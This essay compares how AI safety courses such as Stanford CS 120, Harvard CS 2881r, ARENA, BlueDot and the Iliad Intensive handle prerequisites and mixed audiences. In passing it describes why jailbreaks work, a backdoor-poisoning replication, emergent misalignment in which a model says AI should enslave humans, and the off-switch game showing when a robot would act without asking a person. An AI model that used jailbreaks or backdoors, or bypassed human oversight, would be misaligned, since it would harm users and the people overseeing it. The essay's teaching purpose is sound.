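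In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report that critics of Congress think politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. Regular use probably teaches people about the pace of change, but it wouldn't teach an official that a company's reward model might favour flattery, or which documents to request to check.

### Questions that mathematics doesn't settle

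Supporters of open courses also argue that many of the hard questions in AI safety aren't technical. One example comes from the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, compiled by the researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained on.) Ngo gives students Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He then asks whether "what the human wants" means what they say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection, and how to define alignment with a group.

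Working out what a group prefers is harder than it looks. Suppose three people compare three ways a chatbot could respond to a question about abortion: explaining both sides, declining to answer, or giving an opinion.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| Ben | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |
| Chloe | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |

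Two of the three prefer explaining both sides to declining, and two prefer declining to giving an opinion. But two also prefer giving an opinion to explaining both sides, so whichever answer is chosen, a majority prefers another.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all of these comparisons would give the three answers the same score, because each wins half the time. With equal scores, the formula π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) leaves the relative probabilities of the answers unchanged. The chatbot would keep favoring whichever answer it gave most often before, a default that none of the three people chose.

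The developer can't use mathematics to determine whose ranking should win, or whether a developer should decide. Students of philosophy, law or politics may have more to contribute on those questions than engineers do. Still, a student who didn't know the formula would probably miss that the matter was already decided by default in the original model. Stanford's CS 120 brings the two sides together in a guest lecture, "Social-Choice Theory for Engineers", on how to combine individual preferences into group decisions.

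Questions about evidence also mix technical and non-technical judgement. Suppose a company reports that its model passed all 100 of its safety tests. If the model fails 3% of the time and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is well below 3%. An official needs only this calculation to ask for more tests. Someone must also decide what failure rate to allow, which depends on what a failure would do and to whom.

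Reading and discussion can also correct mistakes that sound technical. In a comment on *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo's announcement of the early 2022 round, a former participant wrote that they had assumed a superintelligence must pursue large-scale goals because AI "involves an objective function". Reading Ngo's essay on goals and agency during the course showed them that this doesn't follow. The participant also pointed out that the new required readings assumed such goals, and Ngo replaced one with a reading that covered the question better.

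### Who enters the field

Every prerequisite removes some applicants, and not at random. A requirement for proofs and undergraduate machine learning excludes most students of law and history, as well as people whose universities don't teach machine learning. There are few alternatives for them. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), which describes an open course at the University of Texas, calls non-technical AI courses for a broad range of undergraduates "relatively rare". (Other exceptions include an AI safety course without coding at Japan's Shibaura Institute of Technology, and George Mason's UNIV 182, the subject of *From Understanding to Creation* (2026).)

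Stanford's CS 120 syllabus notes that much of the recent writing on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, came from "white male residents of high income countries". It argues that including a wider range of people would improve both understanding and problem-solving, and asks students to consider how an author's social and economic position affects their ideas.

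Participants in the generalist interviews also described the field as young and homogeneous, and said people most often get hired through personal connections. An open course would help outsiders with this only if they got to know people in the field through it. A course without technical prerequisites can still be selective. BlueDot Impact says in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that it rejects more than half of the applicants to that course, which covers what AI can do, its risks and who controls its development.

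### Ngo's curriculum and the reasons for it

AGI Safety Fundamentals grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed technical papers on AI safety. Newcomers kept turning up, but they couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, and the regulars got tired of explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later ran the programme, and Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, worked together on a course to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic led Erwan to open applications online, 230 people from around the world applied.

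The organisers expected the field to need many more people eventually, and thought an accessible course would bring them in. Before the course, people new to AI safety had to work through forum posts of very uneven quality or ask researchers to explain the basics in individual calls. This wasted everyone's time and favoured people confident enough to ask. A shared curriculum would also help people argue about the same ideas and let outsiders see what was missing.

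Some people already in the field objected that serious newcomers could read the sources for themselves, and that those who did were likely to make the best researchers. The organisers found this plausible but thought even very able people would save time with a good reading list.

By late 2021, a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. For eight weeks, participants did the readings and met weekly in groups of four to six for 90 minutes, and then they did a project. They didn't need to know any machine learning, although Ngo expected "some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation". His curriculum often assigned a blog post about a machine learning paper instead of the paper, and suggested the original to people with a strong background.

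Anyone new to machine learning could start with an optional "week 0", which had a lecture, group exercises and a little over two hours of core readings and videos. One exercise asked what would happen to a deep network without its nonlinearities, such as the step that sets negative totals to zero. Ignoring the offsets, two layers would then compute

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

Two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ can be replaced by a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁, and the same is true of a hundred layers. This one line of algebra explains why a network needs more than multiplication and addition. A philosophy student could follow it after learning what a matrix is.

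In his announcement, Ngo said he expected the course to be "most useful to people with technical backgrounds", and the curriculum directed people who wanted practical machine learning skills elsewhere. The tradition has continued nonetheless. MIT AI Alignment published a summer 2026 curriculum for a reading group with almost the same name as Ngo's course.

### How Stanford teaches technical material to a mixed class

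Stanford's CS 120 has no prerequisites, but much of its material is technical. In autumn 2025, an optional machine learning recap in the second session came just before two lectures on reward functions and human preferences. Later lectures covered interpretability, attacks on models, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The readings were mainly technical research papers, and the syllabus linked to guides for students who had never read one.

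Students took a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings, so they couldn't avoid the technical material by choosing a policy topic for their project. The project counted for a third of the grade, and reviewing two other students' projects counted for a twelfth. Students could run an experiment, review the literature or write policy recommendations, but all of them had to find relevant work beyond the reading list.

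STS 14/CS 134 starts from governance and brings in technical ideas where policy depends on them. In winter 2025, its optional machine learning lecture was a recording from CS 120. The second week covered copyright disputes, such as the one between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. A student who knows about scaling laws can see why a rule restricting training data might harm developers, and why developers resist such rules.

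In the week on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, students learned two explanations of why they work. The first is that training gives a model competing objectives, to be useful and to refuse harmful requests, and a clever prompt can make the model favor usefulness. The second is that safety training doesn't cover every kind of input the model can understand, so a request in an unusual form may get through. Neither explanation requires an equation. Students can use the first to ask a company how it trades off the two objectives, and the second to ask which unusual inputs it has tested. The class then went on to audits and disclosure rules.

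Students in this Stanford course could write eight two-page papers or one long one, and whichever earned the higher grade counted. The two-page limit was strict because people who work in governance need to be concise. The long paper could be a technical experiment. One of the teachers, Anka Reuel, was a vice chair for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the seventh week, the class discussed how the drafters of that code could use companies' expertise without letting companies write their own rules.

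### Whether open courses hold back prepared students

A lecturer who can't assume that everyone understands logarithms has to explain them or leave out the derivation of DPO. Either way, a student with a mathematics degree learns less in that hour than they could have. Defenders of open courses usually answer that prepared students can do more demanding work in the same course. They can skip the recap, read the original papers and choose an experiment for their project. Ngo's course also grouped people for discussion by how much they knew about machine learning and safety.

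This answer works well for projects and discussions, but less well for lectures and quizzes, which everyone shares. Ngo (2022) dealt with the problem by writing a second curriculum, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, which assumes that readers have finished the first one and taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or have equivalent knowledge. Even then, Ngo advised most people who intended to work on alignment to get significantly more machine learning experience before reading all of it.

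So the best reply to the objection is that an introduction doesn't have to take researchers all the way. That's convincing where a harder course exists. At a university with only one AI safety course, opening it to everyone does cost the prepared students something, and the instructor has to decide whether reaching the others is worth it. (The charge that shallow teaching misleads students is a separate one, since it concerns the unprepared students too.)

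### Whether a governance course would do instead

Policy students already have courses of their own. SERI recommends *Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions*, a Stanford course that doesn't require technical knowledge. It covers the EU's AI Act, US executive orders, and how existing law on privacy, intellectual property and civil rights applies to AI. A future legislative aide may use all of this but might never need to know what an activation is.

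Defenders of open technical courses reply that knowing the law isn't enough to judge whether a company has complied with it. If a rule requires a developer to test its model for dangerous behaviour, somebody in government has to be able to recognise a bad test. MATS Research's interviews, only a few of which concerned governance, give this some support, since employers wanted governance staff who understood the technology and could explain it to people who didn't. But the interviews also showed that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and much of that knowledge comes from working in government rather than from any course.

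A policy student with room for only one course should probably choose something like STS 14/CS 134, which teaches institutions together with evaluations and jailbreaks. CS 120 makes more sense as a second course. It spends much longer on how developers train models towards human preferences and how researchers look inside them, and the weekly quizzes make it harder to skip the difficult parts.

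## The case for requiring machine learning and mathematics

A student can finish an open course knowing what a reward model is without having trained one. Some instructors think this student has missed the main thing, so they require machine learning so that everyone can run experiments. Others worry more that the student can't say exactly what "aligned" means, so they require mathematics. These two arguments lead to different courses with different students, though people often treat them as one case for technical prerequisites. A software engineer who has never written a proof could do well at ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning engineering, and struggle at the Iliad Intensive, a mathematics course.

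### What Harvard's students did

Harvard lists both kinds of preparation, but its assignments were mostly practical. Homework Zero, the entry test, required applicants to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. The model may say, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

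Applicants worked from a follow-up study by Turner and colleagues. Jay, Natalia and Atticus explain in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* that the study found the effect in models with only half a billion weights, and with other training data, such as risky financial advice. It also found that very small changes to a model could produce the effect. Researchers can keep a grid of weights W fixed and train only one column of numbers b and one row a, so that the layer uses W + ba. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, they train 2,000 numbers rather than a million. An experiment this small is cheap enough for homework, and Barak offered to refund up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs.

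According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course. About half of them were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, of whom perhaps a fifth were doing PhDs.

In most weeks, a group of students presented a small experiment related to the lecture. For the second lecture, Barak planned one that shows why a practical course might still want students to know probability. It starts with the names of 10,000 notable people and gives each name a number P. A prompt then begins "You are X", with the chance of choosing name i proportional to e^(P_i). Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers to favour names that improve a model's test results. In the simplest version, when name i comes up and earns a reward R,

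P_i rises by step size × R × (1 − p_i), and every other P_j falls by step size × R × p_j

where p is a name's current probability. With three equally likely names, a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.3, the chosen name's number rises by 0.2 and the others fall by 0.1. Its probability goes from 33% to 40%. A student who works this out may notice a problem. If every name earns some positive reward, whichever name comes up first gains, even if it's the worst of the three. Subtracting the average reward from R fixes this, because a below-average name then loses probability.

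The first week's experiment showed how easily a result can mislead. Valerio Pepe, a student, asked whether emergent misalignment works in reverse, so that training a model to answer well in one area improves its answers in another. Pepe instructed a small Llama model to follow four ethical principles while answering 6,000 bioethics questions, then removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on its answers. Its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

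The improvement after fine-tuning on bioethics answers may have had little to do with ethics, so it doesn't show that good ethics spreads from one area to another. The model wrote those answers itself, and when Pepe also fine-tuned it on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts, its alignment score on a third set of questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9. The two experiments used different questions and different models as judges, so they can't settle whether the ethical content mattered, but a student who has done both knows which experiment to run next.

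Halfway through the course, students replicated one of five suggested papers with a small change, such as a new prompt, model or dataset. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four and produced a five- to ten-page paper and a poster. They could extend a replication or try something more open-ended. Staff judged the more open-ended projects more on their purpose, tests and review of earlier work. The course reimbursed up to about $500 per final project, though most groups spent much less.

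Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) publishes summaries of its projects. One group repeated an Anthropic experiment in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations and ask the model to name the concept. Their Llama model named it correctly 20% of the time, but the ability was fragile and depended on the prompt. Another group fine-tuned 175 models to measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The trigger worked half the time when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Close to that level, identical data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others, so a team that trained only one model could have reported either result.

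The head teaching fellow thinks this kind of checking is a good job for universities. Many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and somebody needs to find out when it stops working. Students need programming skills and some experience of training models to do that. But not every project depended on those skills. One tested how well five language models draft civil complaints for people without a lawyer, and found that between 5% and over 30% of the case law was invented. For that project, legal training was probably more useful than a second course in machine learning.

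Barak was less sure about the lectures, which also covered economics, warfare and regulation. Posting as boazbarak (2025) in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he wrote, "I always have a fear that students are not learning as much" when classes get too philosophical and lack hands-on work. He found it hard to set weekly homework for such a broad course. But he was fascinated by the class's discussion of model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. He works part-time at OpenAI and thought the discussion might influence his ideas about its specification.

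This was a teacher's impression about a month into the course, and nobody had measured what students learned from each part. Students later gave the course 4.43 out of 5 in Harvard's evaluation, but that score can't separate the effect of the experiments from that of the famous guest speakers. The case for practical work rests more on examples like Pepe's, where a second experiment changed the meaning of the first.

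### Winning over machine learning researchers

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had another reason to require deep learning. In 2022 it released Intro to ML Safety, a course by its director, Dan Hendrycks. Its announcement, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, praises Ngo's curriculum as the best conceptual overview of the field. But it argues that most teaching materials assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival, and that machine learning researchers might not share that openness.

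Hendrycks therefore taught safety mostly through problems these researchers would recognise, such as models that fail on unusual inputs, and left most discussion of existential risk until the end. Students wrote programs to detect anomalies and hidden triggers, and used interpretability tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics. The last assignment encouraged them to judge the arguments about AI risk for themselves.

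By spring 2023, the eight-week online version asked for familiarity with deep learning, multivariate differential calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023) links to a review lecture so applicants can check their level, and tells those who are unsure to apply anyway.

This is a good argument for having a course for researchers, but it doesn't show that other courses should require deep learning. The approach also has a drawback, which is that Hendrycks left out research areas with no experimental machine learning, so students mainly studied dangers that somebody already knew how to test for.

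### ARENA and learning by building

In their report on the second Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a six-week bootcamp held in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall call hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for people starting a career in AI safety. Some participants said their undergraduate degrees hadn't covered transformers. The organisers wanted people to be able to use techniques rather than just read about them, so participants spent most of their time on programming exercises, often in pairs.

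In the survey, 14 of 16 respondents strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed. The respondents had chosen to spend six weeks on the bootcamp and were rating their own progress, so the results are weak evidence of how it would compare with a good textbook. The organisers planned to measure skills more directly in future.

Participants' complaints are more informative. They gave the unit on transformers and interpretability, in which they built a transformer from scratch, a median score of 9 out of 10 for how well the material was structured. They gave reinforcement learning 6 and training at scale 5. Some who wanted to learn about RLHF or large-scale training felt they had learned only a little, because the software libraries they used hid the important details. The organisers then planned more work from scratch.

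Writing code isn't enough. The exercises seem to work best when students have to write the part they are trying to understand.

ARENA planned its ninth bootcamp for October and November 2026, with around 30 places. It has an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave (ARENA, 2026). In the last week, participants usually replicate a paper. They need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. A few weeks before the start, they get about eight hours of preparatory work. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food.

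### Making vague ideas exact

The case for requiring mathematics starts from the complaint that researchers argue about whether an AI has goals, seeks power or would accept being switched off, often without agreeing on what these terms mean. An experiment can't settle such an argument until someone specifies which results would count as evidence.

Stanford's MS&E338 emphasises formalising ideas. Its course notes begin with reinforcement learning and the interface between an AI and its operator, then cover reward hacking, reward uncertainty and reward learning. The course is about future superintelligence rather than current models, which limits what students could learn by experiment.

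*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper on the reading list, shows how formalising can help. Suppose a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot doesn't know U but tries to get the person the best result on average. If the person always decides correctly, the three choices are worth:

- acting: E[U]
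- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose the value U of a robot's action is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting without asking once e is above 0.4. If the robot is certain that U is 10, asking has no benefit even when the person never makes mistakes.

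The claim that a well-designed AI will let people switch it off now has two conditions. The AI must be uncertain about what people want, and people must be right often enough. A student can also see that the claim assumes the AI is already trying to do what's best for the person, and getting it to do so is most of the alignment problem.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, has taught a course called *Mathematics for AI Safety*, whose lecture notes appear on the Toronto course's list of similar courses. In the abstract of his talk *Math (education) for AI safety*, Levine (2023) gives a practical reason for teaching mathematicians about AI safety: "Many of today's math majors will be tomorrow's AI engineers." The talk was also about helping them think through the ethics of AI.

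In spring 2026, Levine helped to mentor a student project that tried to define an AI's motivation. Cornell (2026) gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting coins in a game. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, training rewards running right as much as looking for coins. The project explores two definitions, one based on the smallest change to the agent's surroundings that alters its behaviour, and the other on the smallest such change to its training. If somebody moves the coin and the agent still runs right, it probably wasn't after the coin. But both definitions depend on how the size of a change is measured. Moving a coin ten squares could count as a smaller or larger change than removing a wall, and the choice of measure could affect what the agent appears to want.

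John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave students practice at this in an earlier six-week training programme. In one exercise, groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define a "boundary", such as the one between a living thing and its surroundings. The hope was that a safe AI might be one that respects people's boundaries. Everyone then worked on one group's definition, looking for mistakes and asking what would go wrong if somebody relied on it.

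A group might propose that B is a boundary between an inside I and an outside O if, for anyone who knows the state of B, the outside reveals nothing more about the inside:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) · P(O | B)

A cell's membrane roughly fits this formula, since the outside mostly affects the cell through it. But the surface of a rock fits too, and a surgeon operating with a patient's consent crosses the same boundary as an attacker with a knife. The formula doesn't account for consent, so an AI that respected boundaries in this sense would refuse to perform surgery even when the patient agreed to it. The group learned this in ten minutes, and an hour of discussion might not have revealed it.

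Another exercise asked students to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical statement and prove it. Wentworth thought this one went wrong because many students wrote down a definition without claiming that anything followed from it. Formalising an idea takes both a definition and a claim about what follows from it, and a course that stops at definitions can leave students with impressive notation but no claim to test.

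### Which mathematics

"Mathematics" is also too broad to be a useful prerequisite. Some years ago, RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* taught mostly set theory, logic and computability (the study of which problems a computer can solve at all). These topics matched the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and RAISE hoped to add machine learning later. A student who took it would still lack much of what the current Toronto course uses.

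The Fields Institute course covers the theory and geometry of neural networks, forecasts of AI capabilities, attacks on models, and scalable oversight. One week is on game theory, including bargaining and collusion between AI agents. Another is on utility theory, causal models of incentives, and why agents with different goals might all seek power. The organisers argue that the field is "unusually accessible to new contributions" because so many basic questions are open. That is a good reason for a mathematician to take the course, although it may also mean that nobody has yet found the right questions.

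The Iliad Intensive is the most demanding of these courses. It runs full-time for about a month and is meant for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad (2026) published the materials from its April course, which had a module for each of 20 days. Students prove results about ideal reasoners, about what a judge can verify by listening to two AI systems debate, and about when a hidden message is undetectable.

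For the day on reinforcement learning, students chose between code and proofs. The coding group followed an ARENA lesson and programmed agents that learn to cross a small grid. The theory group proved that some of the same methods work. One of these, policy iteration, repeatedly measures how good the agent's current strategy is and then improves it. If γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, then after k rounds

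remaining gap from the best strategy ≤ γᵏ × original gap

With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds close at least 90% of the gap. The theory group knows the method succeeds on every grid, whereas the coding group has only seen it succeed on one. But the proof assumes a table with an exact value for every situation, which a large neural network doesn't have, so the guarantee doesn't apply to such a network.

Participants generally liked the course and recommended it, but the teaching was uneven and some were not convinced by the choice of topics. One commenter also objected to a formal argument in the materials. According to the argument, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, but with less money. Its conclusion is that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility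 function can represent.

A simple case casts doubt on this. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with $1 less to spend, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. No utility function can represent these preferences, because Oslo would need the same score as both Rome holidays, which must have different scores. The agent could lose a dollar by swapping Rome for Oslo and then Oslo for the worse Rome holiday, but it can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. The commenter, who had written about the issue before, thinks the controversy has mostly been resolved in favour of the objection. Mathematical training helps people find such gaps, but a student who can barely follow the notation may trust the conclusion too much.

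### Where the practical and mathematical cases conflict

Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous future systems will resemble current ones. If they do, experiments on today's models teach students about the real problem, and learning to do experiments well is the best preparation. If they don't, a student could spend months on the quirks of models that nobody will use in five years. Theorems about ideal agents may stay useful longer, but only if future systems are similar enough to those agents.

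Some people who favour theory even call standard machine learning courses a poor use of time. A typical course spends weeks on basic networks and on methods such as random forests, which combine many simple decision rules and rarely come up in alignment theory. They argue that a theorist can keep up with machine learning by reading and listening to researchers, and can learn from engineers' mistakes without repeating them. They make this claim only about theoretical work, not engineering.

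Supporters of practical training reply that programming forces people to think concretely and lets them test an idea within hours, as in Pepe's experiments, which makes it harder to stay wrong. Wentworth's programme emphasised theory but also had a week of experiments. In one exercise, students read summaries of research papers and looked for ways each experiment might not have measured what its authors thought it did.

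The theorists are right about random forests, but their objection is much weaker against a short practical unit. Iliad spends one of its 20 days on machine learning engineering, with separate morning groups for people with different experience. Learning what a training run looks like seems worth a day.

Iliad teaches students to prove limits on how badly an explanation of a neural network can fail, then shows that these limits become useless even for simple models because they allow for the worst case. A student who never learned this might overestimate what proofs can currently guarantee about a large language model.

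A course can also teach both. *About This Course* (2024) describes an alignment class that spent roughly its first half on idealised AI systems, whose behaviour can be described precisely, and its second on practical techniques for language models. Students were supposed to test the assumptions of the idealised models and see whether the conclusions changed. The order is sensible, but the course is demanding for students with only one kind of background.

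In a first course, the case for requiring practical machine learning is stronger than the case for requiring mathematics. A student who has learned Python and trained one small network can take part in a replication and get quick feedback from the results. The mathematics a student needs depends much more on the research area, and many students first find out which area interests them in an introductory course.

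### Whether an entry test is fairer than a prerequisite

Critics say prerequisites select for credentials rather than ability. A graduate course on a transcript shows that somebody attended a university that offered it, but they may remember none of it. Someone who learned the same material from free lectures has nothing to list.

Some of the strictest courses are more flexible than this suggests. Iliad looks mainly for mathematical expertise, which it says typically comes from a degree, and admitted 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026. One reader who wasn't a mathematics major, but had taken university calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, was told they would probably have got in. For the courses from August onwards, Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) gives "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection, but a famous university's name could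 easily raise that estimate.

An entry test lets self-taught applicants demonstrate their skills. In 2025, a six-week online course in mathematical alignment gave applicants two problems, one fairly easy and one hard. The organisers wanted the skills of a mathematics major but didn't require a degree, and they welcomed partial solutions. They also used the answers to set the course's difficulty, which they couldn't have done with a list of prerequisites. ARENA uses a coding assessment followed by an interview.

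Harvard's homework-based entry test did less to widen access, because only students at Harvard and MIT, both highly selective universities, could apply. The staff also considered applicants' backgrounds as well as their scores. The course required proficiency with proofs, but the homework tested programming, so a good programmer who had forgotten how to write a proof could have passed, and a strong mathematician with little coding experience might have failed.

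The homework also took up time during the summer, with no promise of a place. That probably selected for motivation, which the course needed. The head teaching fellow thought the course worked partly because students wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. But even with computing costs refunded, the homework would also have favoured students without a full-time job.

A test is therefore fairer than a transcript only if it measures what the course will use and people can prepare for it without enrolling somewhere expensive. ARENA sends out about eight hours of preparatory exercises, but only to people it has already accepted. Giving similar material to every applicant before the test would help those who can learn quickly but haven't had the chance to study the subject.

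## Tiered courses and how they divide students

Tiered courses are meant to keep applicants whom an entry test would turn away. They teach the material at different depths depending on students' backgrounds, either within one course or across a sequence of courses.

The argument for tiers goes back to a Cambridge reading group, the one behind Ngo's curriculum, that suited neither newcomers nor regulars. Its organiser, who later co-founded BlueDot, concludes in *How educational courses help build fields* that "A space for everyone is a space for no-one". Organisers can aim at one audience, as long as they try to offer the others something else. They should also state prerequisites, such as being able to program a neural network with a standard library, so that people can tell where they belong.

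Stanford's CS 120 teaches technical material to a mixed class, but teaching at a single level limits what a course can include. BlueDot dropped a week on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, from its alignment course. One person who wanted to teach the subject thought this was reasonable, because many participants would have wondered "why was I taught this". People who could have used that week then needed a separate course, which this person was considering creating.

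### What balanced complaints can show

BlueDot gave everyone on its March 2024 alignment course the same core readings and videos. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that these received an average rating of 4.35 out of five, across 6,118 ratings. Almost all the very low ratings came from people who found something too easy or too hard. The two groups were about equal in size and complained about the same material. Jones took this as a sign that BlueDot had "struck the right balance" and shouldn't split the course by technical skill.

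Equal numbers of complaints don't show that on their own, because a course that suits almost nobody can produce them too. Suppose two classes of 100 people take the same course and say what they thought of the level:

| | Too hard | About right | Too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Class B | 45 | 10 | 45 |

In both classes, as many students complain that the course is too easy as complain that it is too hard. Splitting the course would help 10 students in class A and 90 in class B. Even without a split, the teacher of class B could suit 45 students instead of 10 by writing the course for beginners rather than aiming for balance.

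When people disagree about how hard a reading is, their preparation probably differs. If so, making the reading easier or harder would replace one complaint with the other, and only giving people different readings could satisfy everyone. This part of Jones's evidence therefore slightly favours splitting the course.

The number of complaints, which Jones also relied on, is better evidence. Very low ratings were rare, so BlueDot's participants look much more like class A. The ratings may miss some people who struggled, since someone who gives up on a paper might not return to rate it. But 74% of participants attended the last session before the project phase, so even if everyone who was missing had left because of the level, about three in four found it tolerable. BlueDot also sent its final survey to people who had dropped out early. Only 6% of responses asked for more technical content,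 and 3% complained that the course was too intense or took longer than advertised.

High ratings can hide a bad fit for some participants. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that the session on interpretability had the highest-rated resources of the course but also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the material very hard. Presumably, those who could follow it rated it highly enough to outweigh everyone else's scores.

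Several participants suggested spreading that session over two weeks, which would be much less work than running two courses. BlueDot was probably right not to split the course in 2024, because few people complained. How those complaints were divided adds little to the case. BlueDot also considered admitting only people with strong research skills, but too few applicants would have qualified.

### Preparatory units and optional work

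A preparatory unit is the smallest change an organiser can make. BlueDot used to have one, a "week 0" on machine learning with readings and exercises but no discussion. Participants were supposed to finish it in the same week as an icebreaker meeting, and many confused the two. For the June 2024 round, BlueDot dropped week 0 and moved its essential material into week 1 (BlueDot Impact, 2024). It also made some readings optional after realising that the rest of the course didn't depend on them. Organisers can easily fill a preparatory unit with whatever machine learning courses usually start with, so they should check which later session uses each item.

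BAIST (2024), a student group at Brown University, left its preparatory material entirely to self-study. Students who had taken a relevant computer science course, or had significant experience, could "probably safely skip this", and anyone worried about their preparation could contact the organisers. This approach takes almost no effort to run, but nobody finds out whether a student did the work, or was right to skip it, until that student gets lost in a later session.

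Optional technical exercises help people who want more than the course gives them. BlueDot added some to three sessions after the March survey, and by June it was also pointing participants to ARENA's materials. Some people still wanted more coding. When the projects began, participants often got stuck on implementation and asked for more help with research engineering.

Perhaps few people do optional work. In the March round, most of the optional readings had at most about 20 readers each. Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core material, but acknowledged that those 20 might be the most committed people on the course.

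Substitute materials seem to work better than extra ones. Some participants in June found an introductory video too basic and tended to like the more detailed one BlueDot offered as an option. An earlier curriculum by Ngo also let people who already knew a reading choose another from a list. Substitutes take no extra time, which may be why busy people use them.

### Sorting the discussion groups

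An organiser can also assign everyone the same readings but sort participants into groups, as Ngo's course did. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, BlueDot Impact promised to sort groups again for the round that began in February 2023. It mainly wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected 25–50% of participants to have other backgrounds.

In March 2024, BlueDot still had what Jones calls "less technical cohorts", whose members were especially likely to find the interpretability readings difficult. These cohorts meant the course was already partly split, although Jones decided not to split it. Sorting students lets each group go at its own speed, but it also puts the confused students together, with only the facilitator to help them.

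People in a mixed group can teach each other. In one of the participants' favorite activities, each person researched a topic, explained it to a partner, and then discussed it with the whole group. An engineer could explain to a lawyer how a training method works, and the lawyer could explain what a regulator can demand. The activity went badly when one partner hadn't prepared.

Sorting also makes scheduling harder. After the learning phase in March, BlueDot rearranged the groups so that people with similar projects could help each other. Attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session, and some participants complained about new meeting times and the loss of a group they knew. In June, BlueDot kept groups together and lost far fewer people between the two phases. But it also introduced templates, sample projects and regular goal-setting, so the rearrangement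 may not explain the whole difference.

Sorting groups by background would also make it harder to place people in new groups when others drop out. In June, BlueDot had to disband some very small groups and move their members to other groups, which frustrated participants and facilitators. If each new group also had to be at the right technical level, there would be fewer to choose from.

### Separate technical and policy programmes

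AISST, a student group at Harvard, runs two introductory reading groups, called fellowships, side by side. Students in the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* should already know the basics of deep neural networks, stochastic gradient descent and reinforcement learning. They often read research papers and don't discuss what the technical problems mean for governance. The *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* requires no previous experience and covers legal liability, export controls on chips, and competition with China. Each fellowship lasts eight weeks and has typically had over 100 applicants for about half as many places.

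This arrangement lets students spend all their time on what they came for, but the organisers have to maintain two curricula and find facilitators for both. Students who join both fellowships have four hours of meetings a week.

By contrast, *Get Involved* from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) lists one introduction for everybody in autumn 2026, covering both technical approaches and policy. Machine learning experience helps an application but isn't required. Only one of the nine units in MAIA's spring curriculum was on governance, so a future official would get a mainly technical course. MAIA refers people who want more policy to the Harvard fellowship. A student group without a similar programme nearby would have to run its own policy programme as well, or leave policy students with a single unit.

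Students in separate programmes also lose the chance to argue with each other. Suppose a policy student proposes that companies should report every case of reward hacking. An engineer might reply that a single training run can contain thousands of small cases, and ask which ones matter. The policy student could then ask how a regulator would know if the company had left out the serious ones. If the two are taught separately, the policy student may never learn that the rule is unworkable, and the engineer may not have to think about enforcement at all.

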